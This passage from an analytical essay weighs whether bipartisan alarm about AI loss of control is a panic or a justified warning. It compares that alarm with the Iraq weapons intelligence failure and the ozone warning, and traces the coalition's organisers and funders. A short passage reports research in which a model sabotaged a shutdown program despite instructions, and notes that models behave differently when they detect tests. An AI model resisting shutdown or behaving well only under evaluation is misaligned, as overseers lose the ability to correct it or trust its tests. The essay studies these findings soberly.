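| Consensus | Majorities in both parties say AI is developing too fast; prominent critics reject the extinction story | Yes. There is consensus about speed, but not about extinction |
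| Disproportion | The size of the danger is itself in dispute | Not for loss of control; in part for present harms |
| Volatility | Less than three months have passed since Coxon's post | Not yet |

About as many people were uneasy about AI seven months before Coxon's post as three weeks after it, which does not look like a sudden panic. But the two figures come from different pollsters, and neither asked about extinction. People who already thought AI was moving too fast could have become much more frightened without changing their answer.

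Hostility is also harder to interpret than in the older cases. Wertham's campaign could blame publishers, and the satanic abuse scare could blame supposed cultists. If humans lost control of an AI, the immediate threat would come from a machine, although the public could still blame its builders. Some of the hostility in September targeted Coxon instead. Marcus, who rejects Coxon's prediction, objected that people apparently on the right were calling Coxon a Democratic operative without real evidence and spreading falsehoods about his career. Tenbarge repeated a report that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks. Marcus said Coxon had spent about three years in total at OpenAI and Anthropic, most of it at OpenAI. Marcus thought this qualified Coxon to describe what people at those companies believe, but not to speak with authority on everything in the warning.

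Disproportion is the criterion that distinguishes a panic from a justified alarm, and it is easier to assess for narrower claims. If Stokes is right about how little water data centres use, some warnings about their effect on the national supply are exaggerated, though a data centre could still strain a local supply. That would be little evidence about whether a superintelligence would obey its makers, and nobody can yet assess whether fears of losing control are disproportionate.

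It will become clear over time whether the alarm is volatile, but even that may not show whether it was a panic. Public concern could fade because new evidence is reassuring or because governments and companies have reduced the danger. It could also fade because people have grown tired of the subject, while the danger stays the same or grows.

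## Two shared warnings compared, Iraqi weapons and the ozone layer

Two other shared alarms are easier to judge because we now know which was right. In 2002 and early 2003, leading Republicans and Democrats wrongly believed that Iraq possessed banned weapons, as did the intelligence services of governments that opposed a war. In 1974, two chemists correctly warned that a common family of chemicals would damage the ozone layer, and by 1988 environmental groups, conservative governments and the largest manufacturer had all accepted the warning.

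### Iraq and the informant called Curveball

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies judged in a joint National Intelligence Estimate that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile laboratories for making them, probably had 100 to 500 metric tons of chemical agents, and could build a nuclear weapon within the decade. After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group found no biological stockpiles, mobile laboratories or revived nuclear programme, and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. In 2005, a US commission with one chair from each party told President Bush that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements, according to the Arms Control Association.

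People could believe that Iraq had the weapons and still oppose the war. Al Gore, the Democratic presidential candidate in 2000, argued against a hasty invasion in September 2002 but said that Iraq had secret supplies of biological and chemical weapons. According to Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, the French president, Jacques Chirac, acknowledged shortly before the invasion that there were "probably other weapons". A government that opposed the war had an obvious motive to deny that the weapons existed, so its agreement looked reluctant and should have been strong evidence.

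The governments' agreement about Iraqi weapons was weak evidence because they shared sources. The claim about biological weapons rested mainly on an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, German intelligence controlled him and passed his information to the Americans, who had no access to him. Germany's agreement seemed among the most significant because it opposed the war, but Germany was also supplying the main source's information.

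The WMD Commission's *Case Study*, the chapter on Iraq in its 2005 report, documents that Curveball's account filled almost 100 American intelligence reports between January 2000 and September 2001. Before those reports, the agencies had said that Iraq could have biological weapons; by October 2002, they said with "high confidence" that it had them. They cited multiple sources for the claim about mobile laboratories, but the three besides Curveball had supplied one report each. One later retracted the claim. American officials had already identified another as a fabricator in May 2002, but nobody withdrew that source's report, so analysts began using it again two months later.

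A hundred reports from one informant are no better evidence than that informant's word, which is no evidence if the informant is a fabricator who would tell the same story whether or not it was true. The commission noticed the same problem in the president's daily briefings, where repeated articles seemed to confirm a claim even when they all came from one source.

Some of the people closest to Curveball had the most doubts. Over lunch in the autumn of 2002, a representative of the service that handled him told a CIA division chief that Curveball might be a fabricator, but added that the service would deny this in public to avoid embarrassment. The division chief thought the warning was "no big deal", assuming that other sources supported the same conclusion. Satellite pictures showed a wall across the route that Curveball said the mobile laboratories used. Analysts suggested that Iraq had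 put up a temporary wall to deceive them. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. He had also claimed he was at a fatal laboratory accident in 1998, but travel records showed that he was outside Iraq at the time.

Curveball explains only part of the error. The nuclear claim depended mostly on aluminium tubes that Iraq had bought. The best later explanation is that they were for artillery rockets. The chemical claim depended mostly on satellite pictures of trucks at ammunition depots. These were different kinds of evidence, but analysts did not judge them separately. One told the commission that much of the confidence about chemical weapons "was built on the BW [biological weapons] confidence", which came from Curveball.

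Every agency also knew that Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, hidden a nuclear programme more advanced than any intelligence service suspected, and obstructed inspectors for years. The commission thought it was reasonable to start from the hypothesis that Iraq still had weapons. But this history could lead people with no other source in common to the same wrong answer, much as misleading bank figures could fool economic advisers who never spoke to one another.

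### What the inspectors found

UN inspectors returned to Iraq in November 2002 under Hans Blix, a Swedish diplomat. Britain and the United States gave them a list of suspicious sites. In testimony to the Iraq Inquiry (2010), Blix said he had expected people who were completely convinced that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction to know something about where they were. The inspectors found illegally imported engines and some undeclared documents at the listed sites, but no weapons of mass destruction. They also concluded that one of Iraq's missiles violated the 150-kilometre range limit, because it had flown about 180 kilometres.

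According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hans Blix says US and Britain relied on flawed information*, the inspectors checked about three dozen sites that the intelligence services had suggested. Suppose someone was 90% sure that Iraq had weapons, and thought that if it did, each of 36 sites had an independent 5% chance of containing some. If Iraq had weapons, the probability of finding none at those sites would be 0.95³⁶, or about 16%, so finding none should have lowered that person's confidence from 90% to about 59%. With a 10% chance at each site, it should have fallen to 17%.

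On 20 February 2003, Blix told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that he still thought Iraq was hiding something but that his faith in the intelligence had weakened. He added that it would be absurd if 250,000 men invaded and found very little. According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blair replied that "our intelligence was clear", using the intelligence to dispute the results of inspections that had tested it.

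American analysts had already discounted failed searches. The CIA told a senior policymaker in a memorandum that earlier inspectors' years of fruitless searches for weapons "indicate they are well hidden". Iraq had in fact deceived inspectors, so an empty site was weaker evidence than it would have been in a more open country. But a search is still more likely to find nothing when there is nothing to find, so each failed search should have lowered the analysts' confidence at least slightly.

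### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were common in refrigerators and spray cans because they are stable and non-toxic. In 1974, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, Irvine, argued that their stability made them dangerous. Almost nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks CFCs down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. The chlorine then destroys ozone in two steps:

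*Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂*

*ClO + O → Cl + O₂*

The second reaction releases the chlorine atom, which can attack another ozone molecule. One atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, which protects people from the radiation that causes skin cancer and cataracts. Chemists could measure the speed of each reaction in a laboratory. Within a few years, instruments on balloons had detected chlorine monoxide (ClO) in the stratosphere.

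According to a timeline from Duke University, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, pressed for a ban on CFCs, while DuPont, their largest producer, maintained that the science did not justify one. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but the case for going further then seemed to weaken. In 1979, the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that CFCs would eventually destroy about 16% of the ozone layer. By 1984, better measurements of the reactions had reduced its estimate to between 2% and 4%. A fair-minded person could then have concluded that the danger had been exaggerated.

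In May 1985, Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that the ozone above their station each October had fallen by more than a third since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. NASA satellite data confirmed that the ozone hole covered the whole continent. Scientists disagreed about whether chlorine, changing winds or the solar cycle had caused it, and American expeditions went to Antarctica in 1986 and 1987 to find out. In September 1987, instruments on a research aircraft flying through the hole measured sharp drops in ozone where chlorine monoxide rose, a pattern that winds or the solar cycle could not easily explain.

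Governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol in the same month, before scientists had analysed the results from the aircraft. The treaty required industrial countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Ronald Reagan supported it over objections from members of his administration. Margaret Thatcher's government had resisted deep cuts during the negotiations, but in 1989 she hosted a conference in London to win the treaty more support.

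Accounts differ on how much the Antarctic ozone hole influenced the treaty. The physicist Art Hobson writes that the discoveries there had no effect on the negotiations, which relied mainly on laboratory experiments and chemical theory. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) says that the hole's political impact helped shape the treaty. Both could be right if diplomats left the unexplained hole out of their calculations while the public worried about it. In either case, a government could back the treaty without being sure of the danger, just as a person can back a ban on superintelligence without being sure it is dangerous.

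DuPont changed its position in stages. It began to support international limits on CFCs in 1986, but in early March 1988 it still told senators, in a letter quoted in Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, that the evidence did not point to a need for "dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March, a panel of more than 100 scientists reported that ozone was also declining over the northern hemisphere and that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole. Nine days later, DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

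Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont was pursuing its economic interests. CFCs were becoming less profitable, the United States was threatening to regulate them on its own, and an international treaty would create a market for more expensive substitutes that DuPont and a few other companies were well placed to make. If so, supporting limits no longer went against DuPont's interests by 1986, and its support was weak evidence that CFCs were dangerous. The reversal of March 1988 is harder to explain by profit alone, because the scientific evidence had changed in three weeks while the market for substitutes had not. The prospect of that market may still have made the evidence easier for DuPont to accept.

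By then, nobody needed DuPont's opinion to assess the danger. Other scientists could examine the measurements, which would have been just as sound if DuPont had kept denying them. The treaty has since ended 99% of the world's production of ozone-depleting chemicals, according to *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances* (2018), and the ozone layer has begun to recover.

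### Which of these features does AI risk have?

Both warnings would have looked impressive to someone who counted only the opponents who agreed. The table compares the evidence behind each warning with the current evidence that humans could lose control of AI.

| Feature | Iraqi weapons, early 2003 | CFCs and ozone, March 1988 | Loss of control of AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurements that no camp controlled | UN inspections, which found no banned stockpiles | Ground stations, satellites and aircraft, which agreed | Outside tests of released models; companies control access to the rest |
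| A mechanism people could test | Weak, because analysts explained away failed searches | Strong, because chemists could test each reaction | Partial: people can test present systems but not a superintelligence |
| Reluctant parties who changed their minds after new data | Blix began to doubt the intelligence; Blair did not | DuPont, though it also stood to gain | Hard to identify among the political camps |
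| Separate chains of evidence | Few, and analysts let one support another | Several, from different instruments and methods | Several, but many rely on the same few companies' models |

Independent measurements existed in both older cases. In Iraq, they contradicted the shared belief, but the governments that wanted war gave them too little weight.

Outsiders can make some measurements of AI systems too. In 2025, the nonprofit Palisade Research reported that OpenAI's model o3 sometimes sabotaged a program that was about to shut it down, even when told to allow the shutdown. Researchers at Google DeepMind repeated a version of the test and found that the behaviour disappeared when the instructions were clear that shutdown took priority over the task. Palisade later found that clearer instructions reduced the behaviour but did not eliminate it in every model. Testable claims should develop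 this way, with one group checking another's result and narrowing down the cause.

Such tests are a much weaker basis for predicting a catastrophe than Molina and Rowland's laboratory work was for predicting what would happen in the stratosphere. Chlorine reacts with ozone in the same way in the laboratory and the stratosphere, once chemists allow for temperature and pressure. No comparable law connects the behaviour of today's models with that of a superintelligence. In that respect, the evidence about AI resembles the ozone evidence of the 1970s more than that of 1988, and may be weaker than either.

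AI researchers also face a version of the Iraq analysts' problem. Bengio and colleagues reported in 2026 that models increasingly distinguish between tests and real use, so good behaviour in a test is less reassuring than it seems, though still somewhat reassuring. For example, if a dangerous model would pass a test 80% of the time and a safe one 95% of the time, a pass should lower a 10% estimate of danger to about 8.6%.

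### Why we can't calculate a success rate

A longer list of famous cases would not reliably show how often shared warnings prove right, because the list would depend on what makes a warning famous. People remember Iraq because the weapons were missing and ozone because the treaty worked. Histories of moral panic are full of false alarms, whereas the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* contained only true warnings that governments had ignored.

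A second problem is that a warning that prevents a disaster can also remove the evidence that it was right. The University of Sheffield's *Debunking the Myth of Environmental "Hoaxes"*, written by a student group, describes online commenters who cite the ozone hole, acid rain and the Millennium bug as past hoaxes. Suppose that opponents jointly raise 20 alarms, that 10 are justified, and that governments prevent the harm in eight of those 10 cases. Someone who counts disasters will find two and conclude that joint alarms are right 10% of the time, when the correct figure is 50%. Assuming that every warning prevented a disaster is the opposite error, because it counts the 10 false alarms as successes.

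The ozone warning is unusual because scientists could confirm it after governments had acted on it. The hole still opened every year, and instruments could track the chlorine. The warning about the Millennium bug is harder to judge. Countries that spent little on repairs also had few failures, which suggests that others spent too much, but the low spenders may have benefited from software that others had already fixed. If governments agreed never to build a superintelligence, researchers would have neither measurements of the danger nor countries that took fewer precautions to compare.

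Even an accurate success rate would not be enough to work out the likelihood ratio. Suppose opponents unite over 40% of real dangers and 10% of imaginary ones, a likelihood ratio of 4. Among 100 real and 100 imaginary dangers, they would raise 40 justified alarms and 10 false ones, a success rate of 80%. Among 20 real and 180 imaginary dangers, they would raise 8 justified alarms and 18 false ones, a success rate of about 31%. The likelihood ratio is the same in both cases, but the success rate is lower in the second because a smaller share of the dangers is real.

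### Three attempts at a list

Green (2011) gathered 71 proposed comparisons with the alarm over global warming in *The Global Warming Alarm*, an unpublished study that came out of work with the forecasting researcher Scott Armstrong. Twenty-six of the comparisons met three criteria: the alarm predicted a human catastrophe caused by people's effect on the environment; experts, politicians and the media endorsed it; and it came with calls for strong action. Green reported that none of the 26 forecasts was accurate. The ozone warning seems to meet all three criteria, so the study must either have left it out or counted it as wrong.

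The statistician Andrew Gelman had worked on one of the other cases, the risk of lung cancer from radon gas in homes. In *An interesting but flawed attempt to apply general forecasting principles* (2013), he liked the general approach but objected that the coding of radon implied that the gas prevented cancer, when the usual estimate is that it causes several thousand extra cases a year in the United States. A list with sensible criteria can still mislead if the people who judge the outcomes have a stake in the answer.

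Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, reached nearly the opposite result. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as needless regulation and accepted only four as false alarms: the American swine flu campaign of 1976, saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the others were real risks, and in another third the science was unsettled. But four in 88 does not measure how often warnings are false, because the list began with critics' complaints rather than with warnings, and a case counted only if a government had regulated the supposed danger and there was high confidence that it was harmless. The false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism did not count because no government had acted on it. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, also objected that an earlier version of the study labelled highly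 uncertain risks as real.

Allan Mazur of Syracuse University used a better method. According to Resources' review of his book, *True Warnings and False Alarms*, he took 31 public controversies about technology and health between 1948 and 1971 from a list that another researcher, Edward Lawless, had published in 1977. Lawless had chosen the cases before many of the outcomes were clear, so hindsight had less influence on the selection. Mazur then judged the warnings using another generation of evidence and found that 18 of the 31 (58%) were valid.

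Valid warnings were more likely to have started with ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than with a government official or a campaign group. They were also more likely to have appeared when no other health scares were in the news. The amount of publicity made no difference. By these standards, the ozone warning of 1974 had a promising origin. But with only 31 cases, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 41% and 74%, even if the cases were a random sample. Lawless also listed only warnings that had become controversial, and most concerned limited risks to health rather than a threat to civilisation.

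None of these researchers set out to measure whether agreement between political opponents distinguishes true warnings from false ones. A list that could answer that question would need:

- warnings drawn by a fixed rule from records of the time, such as every technological danger discussed in a legislature over 20 years
- warnings that united opponents, warnings that only one camp supported, and real dangers that nobody noticed
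- a record of who shared a source, made by people who do not know how each case ended
- judgements of whether the danger was real, not merely whether a disaster happened, by people who do not know which camps had agreed
- a category for cases that nobody can yet settle

Researchers could compile such a list for food additives or pesticides, where there have been many warnings and scientists have had decades to check them. For technologies that might end civilisation, there are very few past cases, and nobody would be left to record the worst outcome.

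## The left-right coalition on AI, 2025 to 2026

Nobody has a record of how often warnings like Sanders and Bannon's turn out to be right. But their coalition is recent enough that we can trace who brought its members together and where many of them got their opinions.

Two nonprofits, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety, did most of the organising. The Center for AI Safety had published the 2023 statement on extinction, and its staff set up a campaign group called Humans First.

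| Date | Event | Organiser |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Bannon, Beck and Rice sign the *Statement on Superintelligence* | Future of Life Institute |
| January 2026 | About 90 people meet in New Orleans to agree on a declaration | Future of Life Institute |
| January 2026 | Two staff members of the Center for AI Safety incorporate what becomes Humans First | Center for AI Safety |
| 4 March 2026 | *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* appears | Future of Life Institute |
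| March 2026 | Humans First launches with a left wing and a right wing | Humans First |
| April 2026 | Humans First becomes a conservative group | Humans First |
| 15 September 2026 | Sanders and Bannon speak at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington | Future of Life Institute |

The fullest account of the New Orleans meeting is a report for The Verge, *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Nguyen, 2026). Guests did not know who else was coming until they walked into the room, where church leaders and conservative academics sat beside union representatives. Those who spoke to Nguyen said Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the institute, had invited them. Joe Allen, a former correspondent for Bannon's programme *War Room*, had also been invited to an earlier trial meeting in Manhattan. According to the institute's own account, *"This is What it Means to be Pro-Human"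 Declares Broad Coalition* (Hardin, 2026), the coalition wrote the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The institute wrote the preamble itself.

Even the least popular principle won 94% approval at the meeting, so only about five people objected if all 90 gave an opinion. Allen was surprised at how quickly they agreed that AI alone should not control lethal weapons, that companies should not profit from children's emotional attachment, and that AI should not have legal personhood.

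The 94% is weak evidence because the institute had chosen the guests and the workshops had given people time to remove whatever they disliked. Nguyen reports that in the institute's February poll, public support for some principles was as low as 69%. The poll may have worded the principles differently, but some of the gap probably reflects who was in the room and what they said to one another.

The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. Emilia Javorsky, who directs its Futures Program, told Nguyen that corporate interests had come to dominate other events. The institute had taken the opposite approach in 2017, when Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis were among those who endorsed its Asilomar principles for AI research. Leaving the companies out meant that nobody could suspect them of shaping the text to suit themselves, but it also excluded the people most likely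 to object. People from the industry could still sign the Declaration afterwards, and Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, has since done so.

Randi Weingarten, the president of the American Federation of Teachers, openly described the coalition as a way to put more pressure on lawmakers. She said her union could apply only so much by itself, but several unions, religious organisations and allies from the other party could make lawmakers nervous.

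### Separate origins or a common source?

Weingarten also gave the most direct testimony that coalition members had started separately. She told Nguyen that the institute and her union had been "on parallel tracks for quite a while without knowing it", since the union had its own guardrails for AI in schools. By then she had been talking to Tegmark for months and had helped draft the Declaration, so her support for the final text was not independent of his. The guardrails are better evidence of a separate origin, but they concern AI in classrooms rather than the risk of AI escaping human control.

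Other members of the coalition had also worried about AI for years. Hollywood's actors went on strike in 2023 partly because they feared that studios would replace them with digital copies, and their union later endorsed the Declaration. In 2019 the Southern Baptists' policy arm published a statement denying that technology could have human dignity or moral agency, a view close to the Declaration's principle against AI personhood. Unions therefore seem to have concluded from experience, and churches from doctrine, that AI needs limits, and neither did so because of the risk of extinction.

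Sanders raised loss of control before the New Orleans meeting, so he did not get the idea from the Declaration. In July 2025 he discussed a "doomsday scenario" in which humanity loses control of AI, according to Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Reveals the AI Doomsday Scenario That Worries Top Experts*. But he also said he had just spoken with one of the world's leading AI experts. On CNN that December, he again attributed the prediction that AI could soon surpass human intelligence to experts (The Washington Times, 2025). Kashmir Reader describes a later post in which he cited Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the most prominent AI researchers to warn of catastrophe. Both had signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* alongside Bannon.

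Sanders has said throughout his career that billionaires have too much power, so that half of his warning about AI does not depend on computer scientists. On loss of control, he defers to researchers, which is reasonable for a senator but means that his opinion adds little evidence beyond theirs.

Bannon's opinion is harder to date. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, which is hostile to the coalition, grants that his and Beck's scepticism might be genuine, after years of commentary on the power of Silicon Valley's elite and on transhumanism, the belief that technology can free people from human limits. Allen, who worked on *War Room*, sees transhumanism as a threat to Christianity because it puts human invention above God's creation. According to Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI*, Allen was summing up his beliefs as "Humans First" by May 2025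 and began talks with the Center for AI Safety about founding a group that summer. His objection to transhumanism probably predates those talks.

However, Allen was never convinced that AI would lead to collective ruin. Transformer reports that he found the warnings of people he calls "doomers" compelling enough to build a social movement on, even if they were exaggerated. If Bannon learned about AI mainly from Allen, then Allen was an independent conservative source for his distrust of the people who build it, but a poor source for the belief that it could kill everyone.

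The best evidence that Sanders and Bannon share a belief about catastrophe comes from the September assembly. *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon* (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026), a Bloomberg report, quotes Sanders warning that AI smarter than humans "will escape human control" and reports him saying that many scientists believe AI could surpass human intelligence. Bannon spoke next, praised Sanders for doing "a great job of summarizing the risk", and referred to the "bottomless pit abyss of the downside". The concern they expressed goes well beyond their shared dislike of billionaires. But Bannon was endorsing a summary that Sanders had based on what scientists believe, so his remark is better evidence that the two men agree than that they reached their view independently.

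Some of the same people and groups also backed more than one of these documents. Bannon signed the Statement, the Declaration and, in May 2026, a letter in which Humans First asked Trump to require safety tests for the most powerful models. According to The Decoder's *MAGA-aligned groups want government oversight of frontier AI models*, the letter's other signatories included Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute and Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that had endorsed the Declaration. Treating the three texts as independent opinions repeats the mistake of the analysts who counted each of Curveball's reports as separate evidence.

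Many of the researchers and campaigners behind the warnings also share a funder. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, recommends grants mainly on behalf of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife. In *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (Coefficient Giving, 2025), it acknowledged that much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from it and its largest partner. A shared funder weakens independence less than a shared informant does, because a grant does not determine what a researcher will find. But grants help determine which researchers can keep working on the problem, and therefore whose forecasts reach senators.

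### The charge of manufactured bipartisanship

In the Dossier article, the conservative writer Jordan Schachtel argues that the coalition's bipartisanship is fake. He claims that effective altruists, members of a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, built Humans First to win conservative support for their programme of AI regulation. Many effective altruists worry about advanced AI, and Moskovitz is the movement's largest donor. Schachtel regards "safety" as a cover for censorship and Allen as a recruit who gave the project conservative credentials.

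Bull Moose Project, a group that supports Trump's "America First" politics, makes a broader version of the charge in *The $43 Billion Machine*. It describes the Center for AI Safety and the Future of Life Institute as fronts for a network of donors whose political giving has gone almost entirely to Democrats. In *Fake MAGA?*, Daily Wire writer Berrien accused Humans First of using a left-wing network to set up its protests.

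Some of the people who spread the charge would lose money or influence if the coalition succeeded. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and then the White House's AI adviser, shared Schachtel's article in a post viewed more than 21 million times on X, according to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*. Musk, who runs an AI company, called the article "troubling". The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog critical of Sacks, says his financial disclosure shows he stands to gain enormously from deregulation. Transformer identifies Schachtel as a policy adviser to Innovation Council Action, a group that Sacks has championed and that opposes candidates who want stricter AI rules.

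These interests are a reason to check the charge, and the evidence supports much of it. Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, who incorporated Humans First, both worked at the Center for AI Safety. An organiser told NBC News that the Center had "incubated" the group and given it a loan. Transformer reports that Open Philanthropy had given the Center more than $10.5 million by early 2024, and that Humans First had not repaid the loan by the summer of 2026. Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it had some reason to play these facts down, which makes its account more credible than Schachtel's.

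Amy Kremer, who chairs Humans First, denies that anyone bought her support. She was a leading organiser in the Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, and helped organise the Trump rally that preceded the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. In the Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* (2026), she said that Moskovitz had not given the Center money for several years and that Humans First was already separate from it when she joined. "We have not taken any money from him," she said. "I don't know who he is." She told Transformer that she had not known what effective altruism was until a couple of months earlier.

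Even if her denial is true, money from Moskovitz could have helped the Center make the loan without her ever dealing with him, though nobody has published the loan's size or traced where the money came from. The Center also helped recruit her. Brendan Steinhauser, a former Tea Party organiser who now runs another AI safety group, told Transformer that the Center's staff had asked him who could lead the conservative half of Humans First. He recommended Kremer because she is good at drawing large crowds.

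People can get an opinion from a source they do not know about, as did the police officers who photocopied anonymous handouts about satanic cults. But Kremer's stated reasons are not the usual ones of effective altruists. She told the Examiner that she got involved because of stories about chatbots that manipulated children or helped adults kill themselves. When she announced the group's conservative turn, she blamed the billionaires who had removed Trump from their platforms. These reasons make it more plausible that her hostility to AI companies arose separately, but they also suggest that she would have been hostile to the companies in any case.

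Schachtel concedes that the coalition's architects "didn't build" Bannon's and Beck's views but "harvested them". If so, the organisers selected people who already held the opinion, which makes their agreement weaker evidence of AI risk, even if every signatory is sincere.

### The Vatican as a comparison

On 25 May 2026, Pope Leo XIV released *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical (a papal letter setting out church teaching) on protecting the human person in the age of AI. It is a good test of Stokes's suggestion that the Vatican and Silicon Valley's rationalists share a worry about AI.

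Pope Leo's encyclical gives little sign that he shares the concern that AI could cause human extinction. The Verge (2026) reports that it never mentions superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually defined as AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Francis X. Clooney, a Jesuit professor quoted by Harvard Divinity School (2026), says that the encyclical "does not actually tell us much about AI". Leo writes that AI is hard to define and that definitions soon go out of date, and he refers readers to earlier Vatican documents such as *Antiqua et Nova*, a note from January 2025. That note discusses existential risk in a passage on autonomous weapons, but attributes the concern to AI researchers.

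The Vatican's main concern comes from its own tradition. In May 2025, days after his election, Pope Leo XIV explained that he had taken his name partly from Leo XIII, whose 1891 encyclical *Rerum Novarum* defended workers during the Industrial Revolution. He said AI now posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. Catholic social teaching on those subjects long predates computers, so it could not have come from Silicon Valley.

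The Vatican had substantial contact with the AI industry, though. According to the National Catholic Reporter (2026), it has been meeting people from companies such as Microsoft, Google and IBM for about a decade, and Microsoft, IBM and Cisco have signed its 2020 *Rome Call for AI Ethics*. Bishop Paul Tighe, a co-author of *Antiqua et Nova*, also contributed to the constitution that the AI company Anthropic wrote to guide its Claude models. Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah spoke at the encyclical's presentation and said it was "enormously important" for the industry to have critics outside its incentives, according to a later National Catholic Reporter report.

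People who fear extinction from AI also had access to the Vatican. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian who is one of the Vatican's main authorities on AI, coordinated a September 2025 appeal to the pope, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility* (Benanti, Bengio and colleagues). Hinton also helped draft it, and Tegmark signed it, according to a Future of Life Institute newsletter. The researcher John-Clark Levin describes in a Verge report, *The race to AGI-pill the pope* (Hart), how he assembled about three dozen academics, scientists, policy researchers and priests who wanted the Vatican to take AGI seriously.

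The lobbying makes the encyclical more informative, because the text would probably have mentioned superintelligence if the Vatican had simply repeated what its best-known scientific advisers believe. The omission suggests that the Vatican used its own judgement about what to include. Its warning about human dignity is therefore worth counting separately under Barnett's test of predictability, but the encyclical gives the argument from agreement almost no support on extinction. Leaving out superintelligence is also only weak evidence against the danger, because the pope expects definitions of AI to go out of date and so has good reason to avoid predictions about future machines.

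The Vatican's warnings will become harder to treat as independent of those from AI researchers. In July 2026 it hosted a gathering of about 200 people, including 30 Nobel laureates and around 20 leading AI researchers, who signed a declaration on the dangers of combining AI with nuclear weapons. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) quotes the physicist Brian Schmidt as saying that he might reach a million people but the pope can reach two billion. If a Catholic politician warns about AI next year, the warning may have come from the pope, and he may have got it from researchers.

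### Splits and opponents

Humans First lasted as an alliance of left and right for about a month. In March 2026, Allen and Jeremy Ornstein, a former organiser in the anti-Trump climate group Sunrise Movement, joined a meeting in a New York church hall. Exactly a month later, according to the Washington Examiner, the group announced that it was becoming an organisation of "grassroots conservatives". Kremer said left and right use different words and work in different ways. She told Transformer that people in a movement have to trust its leaders, and that her supporters and those on the left disagreed too much about Trump.

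Transformer suggests that pressure from critics with access to the president also contributed to the change. Allen, who wanted a nonpartisan group, left. So did Alexander McCoy, who had led the left wing and was helping to set it up as a separate organisation. The split suggests that the two sides' agreement had depended on organisers who kept them together. It does not show that either side changed its mind about AI, since people who share a belief may still be unable to work with each other.

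By the summer, Humans First was concentrating on data centres. At a data centre protest it co-hosted in New Jersey, Transformer's reporter found Democrats, Republicans and people who disliked both parties. One local organiser, Renee Spaziani, learned only that day that Kremer had helped to organise the January 6 rally. None of the protesters who spoke to the reporter seemed to know much about Humans First beyond its name. This counts against the idea that national campaigners had manufactured the opposition to the data centre. It is weak evidence about extinction risk, because that was not why people were protesting.

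Both parties are also divided. Among Democrats, progressives in Congress proposed banning superintelligence. *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* (Wu, 2026) reports that they want potential presidential candidates to make the ban a priority, which implies that the party has not yet adopted it. The sponsors' allies on the right want a different route. Sanders wants Congress to act, while Bannon told the September assembly that legislation would take too long and that he would prefer an order from Trump.

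The day before the assembly, Trump dismissed existential fears about AI as "a hoax" and rejected new federal rules, according to Shepard and Birnbaum. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said that some guardrails might be necessary but that a moratorium would mean losing the race with China. In May, according to Democracy Now!, Trump had abruptly cancelled a ceremony to sign an executive order on AI regulation, reportedly after warnings from Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Sacks. Transformer notes, however, that by the summer his administration had moved towards a more hands-on approach, including export controls on models it considered dangerous.

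Political committees that support the industry have also promised large sums. Bloomberg Government's *Group Plans $100 Million Midterm Effort to Back Trump AI Agenda* (2026) describes two efforts of about $100 million each. One is Leading the Future, whose backers include Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The other is Innovation Council Action, but Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* later reported that it had produced little beyond a defunct committee and an unpopular video.

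Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, told Axios in June that it had raised $80 million. It has ties to one committee that supports Republicans, one that supports Democrats and one that supports both. Transformer calculated in *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* that at least $5.5 million of the money Public First Action had passed to these committees came from donors it did not name. Its opponents also have undisclosed donors. If the same organisation helps elect a Republican and a Democrat who later issue the same warning about AI, their party labels will make them look more independent of each other than they are.

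### Do Sanders and Bannon represent their camps?

Both men are close to their parties' voters on whether AI needs rules. Transformer cites polls in which 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, and 82% of Democrats and 77% of Republicans wanted regulatory guardrails. No comparable poll shows that most voters in either party expect AI to cause extinction.

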